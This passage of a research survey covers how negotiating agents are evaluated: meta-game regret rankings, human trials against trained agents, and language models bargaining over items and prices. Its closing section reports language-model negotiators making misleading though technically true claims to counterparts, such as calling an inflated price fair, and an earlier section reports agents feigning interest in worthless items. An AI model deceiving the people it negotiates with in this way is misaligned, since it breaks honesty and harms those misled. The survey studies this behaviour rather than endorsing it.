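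The resampling in steps 2 and 5 is called bootstrapping. It shows how much a result depends on which runs were included. With 17 methods and ten seeds there are 170 agents and 28,900 pairings, and Li and Wellman simulated 20,000 games of each pairing. They needed to run these simulations only once, because the later steps average the stored results in different ways. They analysed a million resampled tables.

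The simplest statistic is a method's average payoff against all methods in the table. But this rewards methods for beating weak opponents that nobody would choose. Li and Wellman's main statistic is instead regret against an equilibrium of the meta-game:

$$\text{regret}(m) = u(\sigma^*, \sigma^*) - u(m, \sigma^*)$$

Here $\sigma^*$ is a mixture of methods that is a best response to itself, and $u(m, \sigma^*)$ is method $m$'s payoff against it. A method has zero regret if its payoff against the mixture equals the mixture's payoff against itself.

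The meta-game may have several equilibria, and the ranking of the methods can depend on which one is used. For example, when the methods are the tough, soft and firm policies, players in one equilibrium choose tough 40% of the time and soft 60%. Firm then has a regret of 1.2 and tough has none. In another equilibrium, players choose soft half the time and firm the other half. Firm then has no regret and tough has a regret of 2.5.

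Li and Wellman choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, $-\sum_m \sigma(m)\log\sigma(m)$, which is highest when the mixture spreads its probability evenly over many methods. They argue that this rewards agents that can handle a wide range of rational opponents. In the example, the entropies are 0.673 and 0.693, so they would choose the second equilibrium. But their program only guarantees an entropy within 0.05 of the maximum, so it could return the first instead, which would reverse the comparison of tough and firm.

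### Results for 17 ways of making a negotiator

Li and Wellman tested the framework on two versions of the bargaining game. The first has ten turns and no penalty for delay. The second has up to 30 turns, a discount factor of 0.935 and a 12.5% chance that the talks break down in each round. A point earned one round later is therefore worth about 0.82 points now, so players need to agree quickly.

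The 17 methods fall into four groups.

- **Self-play without search.** Two versions use PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In independent PPO each player has its own networks, and in shared PPO they use the same ones. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) comes from a program that plays the board game Stratego. Neural fictitious self-play trains a best response against a network that summarises past play.
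- **Populations.** Two versions of PSRO use PPO for best responses. Fictitious co-play trains an agent against policies saved at several stages of 32 self-play runs.
- **Search.** One method, Gumbel search, narrows the candidate moves by repeatedly discarding the weaker half. Another follows AlphaZero more closely. Li and Wellman also tested both methods with the search switched off during play, and added Gumbel search to the networks from R-NaD and the two PPO versions.
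- **Fixed rules.** One rule picks legal moves at random, one accepts any offer, and one never accepts and always asks for a split that gives it the maximum payoff.

Li and Wellman applied the usual test, using PPO to search for best responses, and found that most of the trained methods reliably produced approximate equilibria. Differences between the methods were much clearer in the meta-game. The table gives average results for some of them. The Nash product here is the method's average payoff against the equilibrium mixture multiplied by the mixture's average payoff against the method.

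| Method | Regret, no cost of delay | Nash product | Regret, costly delay | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD plus search | 0.002 | 44.0 | 0.000 | 43.7 |
| Gumbel search | 0.010 | 44.3 | 0.005 | 43.2 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 42.0 | 0.045 | 44.1 |
| AlphaZero-style search | 0.092 | 40.8 | 0.075 | 42.6 |
| PSRO | 0.417 | 38.3 | 0.488 | 39.9 |
| Gumbel search, switched off in play | 0.575 | 42.2 | 0.294 | 42.3 |
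| Shared PPO | 0.721 | 32.8 | 1.135 | 31.9 |
| Independent PPO | 0.766 | 30.2 | 0.749 | 36.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.116 | 38.7 | 0.360 | 43.3 |
| Never accepts | 1.801 | 6.6 | 4.542 | 2.3 |
| Accepts anything | 3.189 | 27.0 | 1.918 | 36.0 |

The same four methods lead in both games, in the same order. Fictitious co-play moves up from fourteenth to sixth when the penalty for delay is high, because it produces agents that agree quickly. The rule that never accepts an offer does far worse in the second game, because its refusals delay any deal until most of the value is gone.

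Searching during play lowered regret in all five cases where Li and Wellman compared an agent with and without it. In the first game, regret fell from 0.77 to 0.48 for independent PPO and from 0.72 to 0.35 for shared PPO. R-NaD's regret was already close to zero, so search helped it much less. Search requires 200 simulations per move. It also calculates beliefs about hidden values by assuming that the opponent has been following the searcher's own network, which is more reasonable for similarly trained agents than for people.

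Ranking the methods by average payoff against all methods would have given a different order. In the first game, independent PPO with search had the third-highest average, 6.09, but ranked only eighth on regret, partly because the average counts success against weak opponents as much as success against strong ones.

Li and Wellman also drew best-response graphs, in which an arrow from one method to another means that the second earns the most against the first. They counted how often each arrow appeared in the resampled tables. Both PPO methods were often the best response to themselves, which fits earlier findings that self-play agents adapt too closely to opponents like themselves. R-NaD with search was also often the best response to itself, yet it had the lowest regret in both games. Neural fictitious self-play and fictitious co-play, which train against evenly weighted past policies,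 were not often the best response to themselves. The best response to a policy that accepts anything was one that never accepts.

The evidence for the leading four is fairly strong because the ranking held in two quite different games, but the ranking covers only these 17 methods. A regret near zero means that none of the other methods does better against the equilibrium mixture, though a new method could. The self-play methods trained on about a million games each, while PSRO used a million for each best response over 32 iterations, so its middling results don't come from a lack of training.

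The resampling also slightly favours methods whose runs develop private conventions. When a method plays itself in the meta-game, both sides draw from the same ten runs, some of which are repeated, so they use the same run about 19% of the time. This would never happen between two people who trained their agents separately. In the example with runs A and B, it would raise the method's average against itself from 3.5 to nearly 4.

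### What later work adds

Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by redrawing whenever both sides would receive the same policy or two policies that trained together. Li and Wellman's agents use fixed networks, but Luo and colleagues extend the framework to agents that keep learning during play. In their meta-game, a strategy consists of a type of pretrained policy and a rule for updating it. For Q-learning agents, the update rule is a learning rate. Other experiments use language models.

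Their results show that letting each side choose its own method matters a great deal. An earlier study in which both firms used the same learning settings found strong collusion, with the firms earning about 76% of the possible extra profit, even when one had much lower costs. In the meta-game for Q-learning agents, the low-cost firm does better with a competitive strategy, and most of the collusion disappears. Luo and colleagues assume that each firm knows the other's costs, so their meta-game leaves out the private information that matters most in bargaining.

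*Schedule, Rank, Profile* compares 39 language models rather than training methods, using 28,326 bargaining games. Each pair of models plays up to 80 games, but fewer if their order is already clear. This cut the planned number of bargaining games by 50.5%, the smallest reduction among the ten types of game. More pairs of models were apparently hard to rank in bargaining than in the other types.

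The benchmark converts each game to a win, a draw or a loss and gives each model a single strength $\gamma_i$, so that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. This assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Bargaining may not satisfy this assumption, because the best reply to an agent that accepts anything may do very badly against all other agents.

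### Versions small enough to check exactly

Shrinking the game removes the need for trained attackers. *Extensive-Form Regret Minimization for Negotiation Games* (Hagan, 2026), a Brown University thesis, uses a version with two item types, at most four items and a pool worth 5 points to each player. It has ten fixed instances, a limit of two, three or four offers, and no discounting. A player has at most 16 moves, so a program can store a strategy for every information state and run counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) on the full tree.

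Hagan first ran CFR with each limit on the number of offers. Player 1 earned more with two offers, player 2 earned more with three, and their payoffs were about equal with four. Hagan concludes that whoever makes the last real proposal takes most of the value. This fits the results for two and three offers, because the game ends right after the final offer, so the offer before it is the last that anyone can accept. But by the same reasoning, player 1 should also have the advantage with four offers. Hagan suggests that an even number of offers balances the two sides, but player 1 earned more with two. Since CFR may not reach an equilibrium in bargaining, the four-offer result may reflect the algorithm as much as the game.

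The main experiment compared CFR with a family of algorithms called extensive-form regret minimisation, which consider more complicated deviations, such as following a mediator's advice for a while and then abandoning it. Hagan measured the most a player could gain by deviating in this way in the three-offer game. After 100 iterations, this gain was 1.29 for CFR and 0.82 for the algorithm that considers the widest range of deviations, with two other algorithms in between, as theory predicts.

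These gains are exact, but the ranking is less certain. Hagan used one random seed and stopped at 100 iterations because the results swing widely later. Even the best strategy left a possible gain of 0.82 on a five-point scale, so none of the algorithms had come close to equilibrium by then.

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* uses dynamic programming to compute the exact payoff of optimal self-interested play in games where each player can make only one or two commitments, then measures how far each method's payoff is from it. These errors tend to be larger when the players' interests conflict. For larger games, the benchmark only tests whether a method does better than not negotiating.

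### When the measures disagree

Even with exact numbers, which negotiator is better may depend on the measure. In Li and Wellman's first game, the rule that never accepts has lower regret than the rule that accepts anything (1.80 against 3.19), but its Nash product is only a quarter as high. Someone who cares about both sides would therefore prefer the second rule, even though a self-interested player would prefer the first. Among the trained agents, fictitious co-play ranked fourteenth on regret in that game and seventh on the Nash product.

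In *Configurable Mirror Descent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that lets the user choose a measure, such as summed regret or social welfare. A controller then adjusts the training settings to improve that measure. They note that different measures lead to different equilibria.

Four outcomes of the running instance show how far the measures can differ. The last column assumes that each of player 1's points is worth £10 and each of player 2's is worth £1.

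| Outcome (player 1, player 2) | Social welfare | Nash product | Result for player 1 if the higher score wins | Combined value in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hats deal (6, 8) | 14 | 48 | loss | 68 |
| Equal split (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | draw | 55 |
| Player 1 takes everything (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | win | 100 |
| No deal (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | draw | 0 |

If the higher payoff counts as a win, player 1 loses in the hats deal, and a breakdown in talks is as good as an equal split. An agent that aims to win would try to get more than its opponent, even if that left both with less.

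The problem with social welfare is that the players' points aren't directly comparable. Both players use a ten-point scale, but it doesn't measure how much either player cares about the items overall. In the table, giving everything to player 1 produces the highest combined value in pounds but lower social welfare than the hats deal. So a welfare of 14 shows that the players have found a good trade relative to their own ten-point scales, but not that the total benefit is as large as it could be.

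The Nash product avoids this problem within a single game. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the hats deal still ranks first. But Li and Wellman calculate the product from average payoffs over many games, which hides how each deal divides the pool. If two agents take turns getting everything, each averages 5 points and their Nash product is 25, even though the product in each of their games is 0. Two agents that always split equally also have a Nash product of 25.

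## How do trained agents bargain with people?

The scores in the previous section all came from agents playing other agents. People haven't learned the agents' conventions, and they may turn down a profitable offer because it seems unfair. To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues paid people to play Deal or No Deal against five of their agents, none of which had trained on human games.

### How the experiment worked

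Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and randomly assigned them to play either other people or agents. Participants first read a tutorial and answered four questions about the rules. Only the 71.4% who got all four right went on to play. The results cover 346 people, of whom 217 played other people and 129 played agents.

Everyone played five games without discounting. They earned $2.50 for taking part and $0.10 for each point, so the hats deal in the running instance would pay 60 cents to player 1 and 80 cents to player 2. Those playing other people were in groups of six and played each of the other five once. Those playing agents played each of the five agents once, in random order. A game ended when the players reached a deal, made ten moves without one, or used up 120 seconds.

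According to the appendices to *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, the agents waited about ten seconds before each move, with some random variation, so participants would have had trouble telling an agent from a person by its speed. The screens called every opponent "the other player".

### Choosing five agents from more than 100

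One of the five agents was the DQN trained by self-play, which uses no search. The other four came from a pool of more than 100 agents that Li and colleagues had trained with PSRO, using their search method, GenBR, to find best responses. The agents in the pool differed in their meta-strategy solver, the objective of their search, and how they chose moves after training.

The search could maximise the agent's own payoff, its own payoff minus a penalty for inequality, social welfare, or the Nash product. After training, some agents picked one of their trained policies at each turn, favouring policies likely to have produced the agent's earlier moves. Others kept using GenBR at each turn to search for the best reply to the final mixture of opponents.

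To choose among 113 agents, Li and colleagues played them against each other in every pairing, recorded the payoffs in a table, and then ranked the agents in three ways.

- For competitiveness, they computed an equilibrium of the table and ranked agents by their payoff against it. The self-play agent and two PSRO agents, Comp1 and Comp2, came top under almost every solver.
- For cooperation, they replaced each payoff with the pair's social welfare or Nash product and repeated the calculation.
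- For fairness, they did the same with the gap between the two agents' payoffs, where a smaller gap counted as better.

| Agent | Solver that chose its training opponents | What its search maximises | How it chooses moves after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comp1 | maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | own payoff minus a penalty for inequality | picks one of its trained policies |
| Comp2 | maximum-Gini coarse correlated equilibrium | own payoff | picks one of its trained policies |
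| Cooperative | equal mix of all earlier policies | Nash product | searches for the best reply |
| Fair | maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium | Nash product | searches for the best reply |

An agent with a penalty for inequality ranked among the most competitive. The running instance shows how this can happen, for example with a penalty of half a point for each point of difference between the payoffs.

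| Player 1 keeps | Payoffs | Own payoff | Own payoff minus penalty | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both hats | 6, 8 | 6 | 5 | 48 |
| both hats and a ball | 7, 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 42 |
| both hats and two balls | 8, 4 | 8 | 6 | 32 |

The hats deal scores worst with the penalty because player 2 gets more than player 1. A player 1 with this objective would prefer to get a ball as well. Only the Nash product ranks the hats deal first. The search can calculate the product because each simulation samples values for player 2.

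### What people and agents earned

People playing against people reached a deal in 482 of 483 games and earned 6.93 points each on average. People playing against agents reached a deal in 526 of 547 games. The table gives average payoffs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the product of the two sides' averages.

| Opponent | Opponent's payoff | Person's payoff | Average of the two | Nash product |
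|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 (6.72–7.14) | 6.93 | 48.0 |
| Fair agent | 5.98 (5.44–6.49) | 7.39 (6.89–7.87) | 6.69 (6.34–7.01) | 44.2 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.17 (5.66–6.64) | 6.71 (6.23–7.20) | 6.44 (6.11–6.75) | 41.4 |
| Self-play agent | 6.50 (5.93–7.06) | 5.86 (5.37–6.40) | 6.18 (5.82–6.56) | 38.1 |
| Comp2 | 5.54 (4.96–6.10) | 6.00 (5.49–6.55) | 5.76 (5.33–6.12) | 33.1 |
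| Comp1 | 5.49 (4.87–6.11) | 5.14 (4.56–5.63) | 5.30 (4.93–5.76) | 28.1 |

The self-play agent earned more for itself than the other agents did, but less than people earned when bargaining with each other. Li and colleagues single it out for lowering people's payoffs, although by their own figures people earned even less against Comp1. Comp1 also earned a point less for itself than the self-play agent did.

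Li and colleagues regard the fair agent as the only one whose joint result with people was comparable to the result when two people bargained. The fair agent and its human partners averaged 6.69 points, and the interval overlaps the one for people playing each other. The cooperative agent's interval barely overlaps it.

Li and colleagues picked the fair agent because its payoffs were close to its opponents' in games between agents, but people earned 1.41 points more than it did, the widest gap for any of the five agents. People did better against the fair agent than against another person, and someone who had the agent bargain for them would have earned about a point less than by playing themselves.

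People also did well without any training. Two people together earned 13.86 points per game, more than any pairing of the five agents.

Averaged over the five agents, a person and an agent together earned about 12.15 points per game, 1.7 fewer than two people did. If their talks had failed only as often as talks between two people, with the same average value per deal, they would have recovered about 0.5 of those points. The other 1.2 were lost in deals that left possible gains unclaimed.

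#### Games that ran out of time

The deal rates above exclude games that hit the 120-second limit, which made up 6.3% of games between people and 15.2% of games with agents (98 of the 645 games started by 129 people). If time-outs count as failures to agree, people reached a deal in about 82% of games with agents and about 93% of games with each other.

The agents' delays probably caused some of these time-outs. In a game that lasts all ten moves, an agent waits about 50 seconds in total, which leaves the person 14 seconds for each move. Tough agents may also have kept people negotiating for longer. Li and colleagues don't report time-outs for each agent, so it isn't clear whether excluding them improves some agents' results more than others'.

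### Does it pay to be competitive?

Comp1 and Comp2 had ranked among the top agents at earning points for themselves, but they earned the least when bargaining with people. The self-play agent, which was also trained to maximise its own payoff, earned the most, so these results don't show that pursuing one's own payoff backfires.

The differences between the agents' own payoffs are also uncertain. All five confidence intervals include the range from 5.93 to 6.10, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two agents are equally good. If the estimates are independent, the self-play agent leads the fair agent by only 1.3 standard errors and Comp1 by 2.4 standard errors, or about 1 point. The lead over Comp1 would be fairly convincing if it were the only comparison, but with ten possible pairs of agents, one gap that large could easily arise by chance.

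The effect on people is much clearer. They earned 1.53 points more against the fair agent than against the self-play agent, a gap of more than four standard errors. The choice of agent therefore made a large difference to the person bargaining with it, but may have made little difference to whoever the agent represented.

In games between agents, the competitive agents did well by taking advantage of softer opponents. Against the cooperative agent, Comp1 earned 7.19 and Comp2 earned 6.84, more than the 6.67 the cooperative agent earned against its own copy. Against people, they earned only about 5.5. They also did poorly against the self-play agent, where Comp1 earned 3.75 and Comp2 earned 3.20, while the cooperative and fair agents earned about 5.5 against it. The competitive agents may have lost their advantage with people because people resisted tough demands more than the cooperative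 agent did.

Li and colleagues suggest that the self-play agent's policy was less compatible with how people play. They also suggest that the cooperative agent relied on conventions it had learned from other agents, because its Nash product fell from 44.5 against a copy of itself to 41.4 against people. The fair agent's product rose from 42.6 to 44.2. They don't give confidence intervals, and changes this small could be due to chance.

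They offer two reasons for the fair agent's success. The first is that its solver gave weight to many policies, which prepared the agent for many kinds of opponent. This can't be the whole explanation, because Comp1 used the same solver and had the lowest joint result. The second is that its search maximised the Nash product. This fits the results better, since the two agents that did so had the highest joint results. But those agents also searched for a best reply at each turn, while Comp1 and Comp2 picked from their trained policies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of how the agents chose their moves.

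Each person also met each agent only once. A person who discovered that the fair agent gave generous deals could not ask for more in a second game, and the agents had no chance to learn about a particular person. The results may therefore be a poor guide to repeated negotiations.

### Other tests of agents that don't use language

Few other studies look at people bargaining over several items with agents that make only formal offers. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied 216 people and a set of Bayesian agents in the same trading game, but in separate groups. Each group had three players, who each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. They took turns proposing trades, nine in all.

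The Bayesian agents captured 74–80% of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people captured 59%. The agents made aggressive proposals that other agents often rejected, while people tended to propose fairer trades.

The Bayesian agents might do worse against people, because they assume that a player accepts any trade that benefits that player. Suppose an agent values blue chips at $0.90 and offers a person one green chip for two blue ones. If the person values blue chips at $0.20, accepting would gain them $0.10 and the agent $1.30. The person might refuse because the trade seems unfair. The agent would then conclude that the person values blue chips at more than $0.25, and rule out the true value of $0.20 for the rest of the game.

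Murthy, Karabag and Topcu (2024), in *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation*, tested their program against people. The program proposes a series of small trades, and its only feedback is whether the other side accepts each one. It assumes that people accept any trade that benefits them, so it treats a refusal as evidence about their preferences. It chooses each offer so that a refusal rules out about half of the preferences that are still possible.

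In a user study, the program got more trades accepted with fewer offers than the other algorithms when both sides wanted mostly the same resources, which is when competition is strongest. The trading has no deadline or discounting, so the program never has to decide whether to wait for a better deal.

A larger test took place at IJCAI 2025, an artificial intelligence conference. According to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, attendees held 1,456 negotiations with autonomous agents for a €1,000 prize pool. Two of the scenarios involved dividing items, survival tools in one and groceries in the other. The organisers announced two winners but don't report what people or agents earned, so the pilot can't yet be compared with Li and colleagues' results. The organisers plan a full league for people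 and agents in 2026.

An agent can also be trained against a model of people, as Green and Plunkett did for eBay. Polanski and Sikora (2025), in *What can we learn from applying machine learning to bargaining?*, used an online experiment to build a model that predicts people's demands when they divide a single good. One of their algorithms imitates people, and another plays the best response to the imitation. They simulated games between the two algorithms, so their results don't show how the best response would do against real people.

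### How people bargain when delay is costly

Li and colleagues' participants lost nothing by waiting except time on the clock. The best evidence on how people might play the discounted versions comes from simpler games with one pie to split and no private values. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 26 people play ten rounds of such a game against each other, with a new partner each round. In other treatments, people played against a language model.

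Two players divided 100 points with up to three offers, and player 1 made the first and third. Each turn of delay multiplied player 1's payoff by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4. Backward induction predicts that player 1 will open by offering player 2 only 16 points. Player 1 would take all 100 points on the third turn, which are worth 60 to player 1 on the second turn. Player 2 must therefore offer player 1 60 points on the second turn and can keep 40, which are worth 16 to player 2 on the first turn.

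People offered 41.7 on average, and nobody offered 16 or less. Player 2 accepted the first offer in 88% of the 130 games. The whole pie was worth only 40 on the second turn, so refusing any offer above 40 was certain to lose points. In 11 of the 15 refusals, player 2 made a counteroffer that would have given them less than the offer they had turned down. A concern for fairness is one explanation.

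An agent trained only against opponents who maximise their own payoff would learn to offer about 16 in this game, and people would probably reject many of those offers. Opening offers fell over the ten rounds as people gained experience, so five games may be too few to show how people would eventually play Deal or No Deal.

People's behavior is harder to predict when values are private. In Fu and colleagues' game, player 2 could see exactly how unequal an offer was. In Deal or No Deal, player 2 sees only how many items each side would get, and so may misjudge whether an offer is fair.

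People may also respond less to the rules than theory predicts. Fu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Heggedal and McKay in which the number of periods did not affect how people bargained, and changes in the discount factor had small and mixed effects. In theory, one extra offer can cut the first proposer's share by more than half.

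## What happens when the negotiators can talk?

The people in Li and colleagues' experiment could ask for the hats, but they couldn't explain why they wanted them or ask what the other player cared about. Lewis and colleagues' original game allowed both, because their players typed messages in English. Players who can talk can tell each other directly what the items are worth to them, but each has to decide whether to believe the other.

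### Claims that cost nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, it doesn't bind the sender, and it can't be checked. A formal offer isn't cheap talk, because it binds the sender if the other player accepts. The signals about outside offers in Konicki and colleagues' version aren't cheap talk either, because the rules require them to be true.

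An offer can carry reliable information if a misleading one would leave the sender worse off. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of language models that negotiate supply contracts for one product, uses an equilibrium of this kind as a benchmark. The buyer is one of two types, high or low, and the seller can't see which. The buyer opens by proposing a quantity and a payment. The low type proposes a contract that the high type would not want to copy, so the seller can infer the type from the contract, and both types reach a deal in the first round.

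Talking carries no such penalty. Suppose player 2 in the running instance truthfully says that their values are (2, 1, 2). If player 1 truthfully answers (1, 3, 1), the two players can work out the table of outcomes and find the hats deal, worth 6 to player 1 and 8 to player 2. But player 1 could instead claim the same values as player 2, who can't rule this out because those values make the pool worth 10. Player 1 then asks for both hats and a ball. Under the claimed values, player 1 gets only 4 points and player 2 gets 6, so the offer looks generous. In fact player 1 gets 7 points, one more than in the hats deal, and player 2 gets 6 instead of 8.

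Player 2 can test the claim by offering player 1 the book and two balls, which would be worth 6 points to player 1 under the claimed values but are actually worth 3. Player 1 must then either accept a bad deal or refuse it and cast doubt on the claim.

Talk may also change nothing. If player 2 ignores every message, player 1 has no reason to send informative ones, and if the messages carry no information, player 2 has no reason to respond to them. Every equilibrium of the game without talk is therefore still an equilibrium when the players can talk.

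### Training on human conversations

Lewis and colleagues paid people to play the game in pairs and collected 5,808 conversations. They trained a neural network to predict what a person would write next, which produced an agent that imitated human negotiators. They then improved it by reinforcement learning. The agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation agent, and training made the messages from high-scoring games more likely. Some training steps still used the human conversations to keep the agent's messages in recognisable English.

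They also added a form of search, in which the agent simulated the rest of the conversation for several candidate messages and sent the one with the highest average score. With both improvements, the agent averaged 8.3 points against the imitation agent, which averaged 4.2. Two imitation agents playing each other averaged about 5.5 each.

Against people, the gain disappeared. The improved agent earned more per deal than the imitation agent (8.0 points compared with 6.2), but it reached a deal in only 57% of its games, compared with 77%. Counting failures as 0, it averaged 4.6 points and the imitation agent averaged 4.7. It had learned to push hard against an opponent that gave way more easily than people do. Li and colleagues' competitive agents had the same problem.

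Lewis and colleagues also found that their agents sometimes showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them and later gave it up as a concession. For example, a player 1 with values (4, 3, 0) could ask for the balls, then give up that claim in exchange for the book. Nobody programmed the tactic, but it may not have come from the reward alone, since the people whose conversations the network imitated could have used it too.

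Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether agents would use a message channel at all. Their agents also divided items with private values, but started without any language. They could exchange proposals in a fixed format, strings of arbitrary symbols, or both. Agents that each maximised their own payoff learned to negotiate fair splits through the proposals but did not use the symbols effectively. Agents rewarded for the pair's total payoff learned to use the symbols to find good divisions.

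Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for a language to emerge. Their agents' symbols meant nothing at first, and selfish agents had little reason to give them an honest meaning. For language models, a sentence like "I want the hats" already has a meaning, so only the problem of honesty remains.

### Language models that divide several items

Few studies test recent language models on Deal or No Deal itself. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* cites four studies as work on the game with large language models, but none of them tests a current model.

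The most informative test so far is *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on six negotiation games, including Deal or No Deal with free conversation. The model played against an untrained copy of itself. To close a deal, one side had to write out a complete split and the other had to accept it explicitly. The reward was the agent's points divided by 5, multiplied by 0.9 for each turn after the first. A score of 1 therefore means the agent got 5 points, half the pool's value, on the first turn.

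Their method, IterPO, repeats three steps.

1. The current model negotiates 400 conversations.
2. A second network learns from these conversations to predict the final discounted reward for any message at any point in a conversation.
3. The negotiator trains against these predictions. For each situation it writes several candidate messages, and training makes the ones with higher predicted rewards more likely.

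The second network does the same job as the payoff estimates in a DQN, except that each move is now a whole message. It lets the negotiator learn the long-term effect of a message without playing out the rest of the conversation. If its predictions were exact and the new model's messages scored at least as well as the old model's in every situation, the new model would be at least as good over whole conversations.

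The table compares IterPO with simpler training methods on Deal or No Deal and on a similar game in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. The scores come from 100 scenarios that the model had not trained on.

| Training | Deal or No Deal | Camping supplies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Imitate the model's own successful conversations | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Learn only from whether a conversation ended in a deal | 0.56 | 0.54 |
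| Score each message without looking ahead | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| IterPO | 0.70 | 0.45 |

In Deal or No Deal, IterPO raised the average discounted payoff from about 2.6 points to 3.5. The trained model revealed its own values less often and made more use of what its partner said. It also gave up items it valued less in return for items it valued more, which negotiation researchers call logrolling. In the camping game, the method that rewarded only agreement did better than IterPO, so IterPO's advantage doesn't hold in every game of this type.

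The score counts only the trained agent's payoff. Logrolling can benefit both sides, but a model that hides its own values while using its partner's can also take more from the partner, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.70 could come from either or both. The partner was also a small model that didn't adapt. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method needs an initial model that reaches enough deals to learn from, because one that almost always walks away gets a reward of 0 whatever it writes.

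Instructions can produce some of the same behaviour. *IB-RL* (2026) also trains agents to talk in Deal or No Deal, but the model is prompted to concede low-value items, infer the other side's preferences from its messages and prefer a moderate deal to none. A model that trades well with this prompt may be following those instructions. Jiang and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by comparing the same model before and after training.

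Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, compared how nine language-model variants divide items with private values. They used the meta-game method described earlier, in which each model counts as a strategy, and added agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents with fixed rules. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid rule called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Models made fewer obvious mistakes when their prompts gave more strategic guidance.

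One of the fairness measures is envy-freeness, which means that neither player would rather have the other's share. In the running example, a player doesn't envy the other if their share is worth at least 5 of their 10 points, so both the hats deal and the equal split pass. The named OpenAI models are all old now, so their ranking is no guide to current ones. It is more useful to know that a rigid rule succeeded against several models, because this shows that a model can look competent against other models and still give in to a stubborn opponent.

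### Who gains from private information?

The most detailed study of honesty in bargaining, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), has a buyer and a seller negotiate only over the price of a single good, such as rice, salt or soap. The same language model plays both sides. The buyer's reservation price is the most they will pay, the seller's is the least they will accept, and the difference is the surplus. In each of up to six rounds, both sides send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint of the two. If they never reach a deal, both get 0.

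For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. Both sides know these ranges, so they know a deal is always worthwhile. In the four versions of the experiment, both sides know both exact limits, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or each knows only its own.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, with 80 negotiations for each model and version. In every case, at least 97.5% ended in a deal. The table shows each side's share of the surplus when both sides knew both limits and when only that side was uninformed. The last column shows the average honesty score of the agents with private information, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest). Another language model, GPT-5.2, assigned these scores after seeing the conversation and both true limits.

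| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, buyer uninformed | Seller's share, both informed | Seller's share, seller uninformed | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% | 1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% | 1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% | 1.36 |

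The less informed side got more of the surplus, although standard theory for similar games predicts that the informed side should capture most of it. The advantage was small for Qwen3.5-9B as buyer but clear in the other nine comparisons.

The opening offers mostly explain this. Suppose the seller's true limit for the rice is $1.60 and the buyer's is $2.40. A buyer who knows the seller's limit typically opens at about $1.70, and a seller who knows the buyer's limit typically opens at about $2.30, so the midpoint is $2.00. A buyer who knows only the range typically opens about a fifth of the way up from its bottom, at $1.38. The seller then opens slightly lower, at about $2.26. If both sides conceded at the same pace, they would meet at $1.82, and the buyer would get almost three quarters of the surplus.

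Uninformed buyers opened below the lowest price the seller would accept in 66% of negotiations, and uninformed sellers opened above the highest price the buyer would pay in 71%. With full information, this happened in only 5–7%. The uninformed agents then conceded more than informed ones, which partly offset the effect of their opening offers on the final price. Their ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this effect to economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that weakness in bargaining can be a strength.

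The informed agents tried to gain an advantage through what they said. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. In the two versions where only one side knew both limits, the informed agents scored about 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, which corresponds to misleading statements that are technically true. The uninformed agents scored 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity, so they tended to trust what they read. But the informed side didn't get a better price as a result.

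To measure the effect of the messages, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices. The uninformed buyer's share fell from about 68% to 60%, while the uninformed seller's share hardly changed. Most of the uninformed side's advantage therefore came from its offers, and the messages added to it mainly when the buyer was uninformed.

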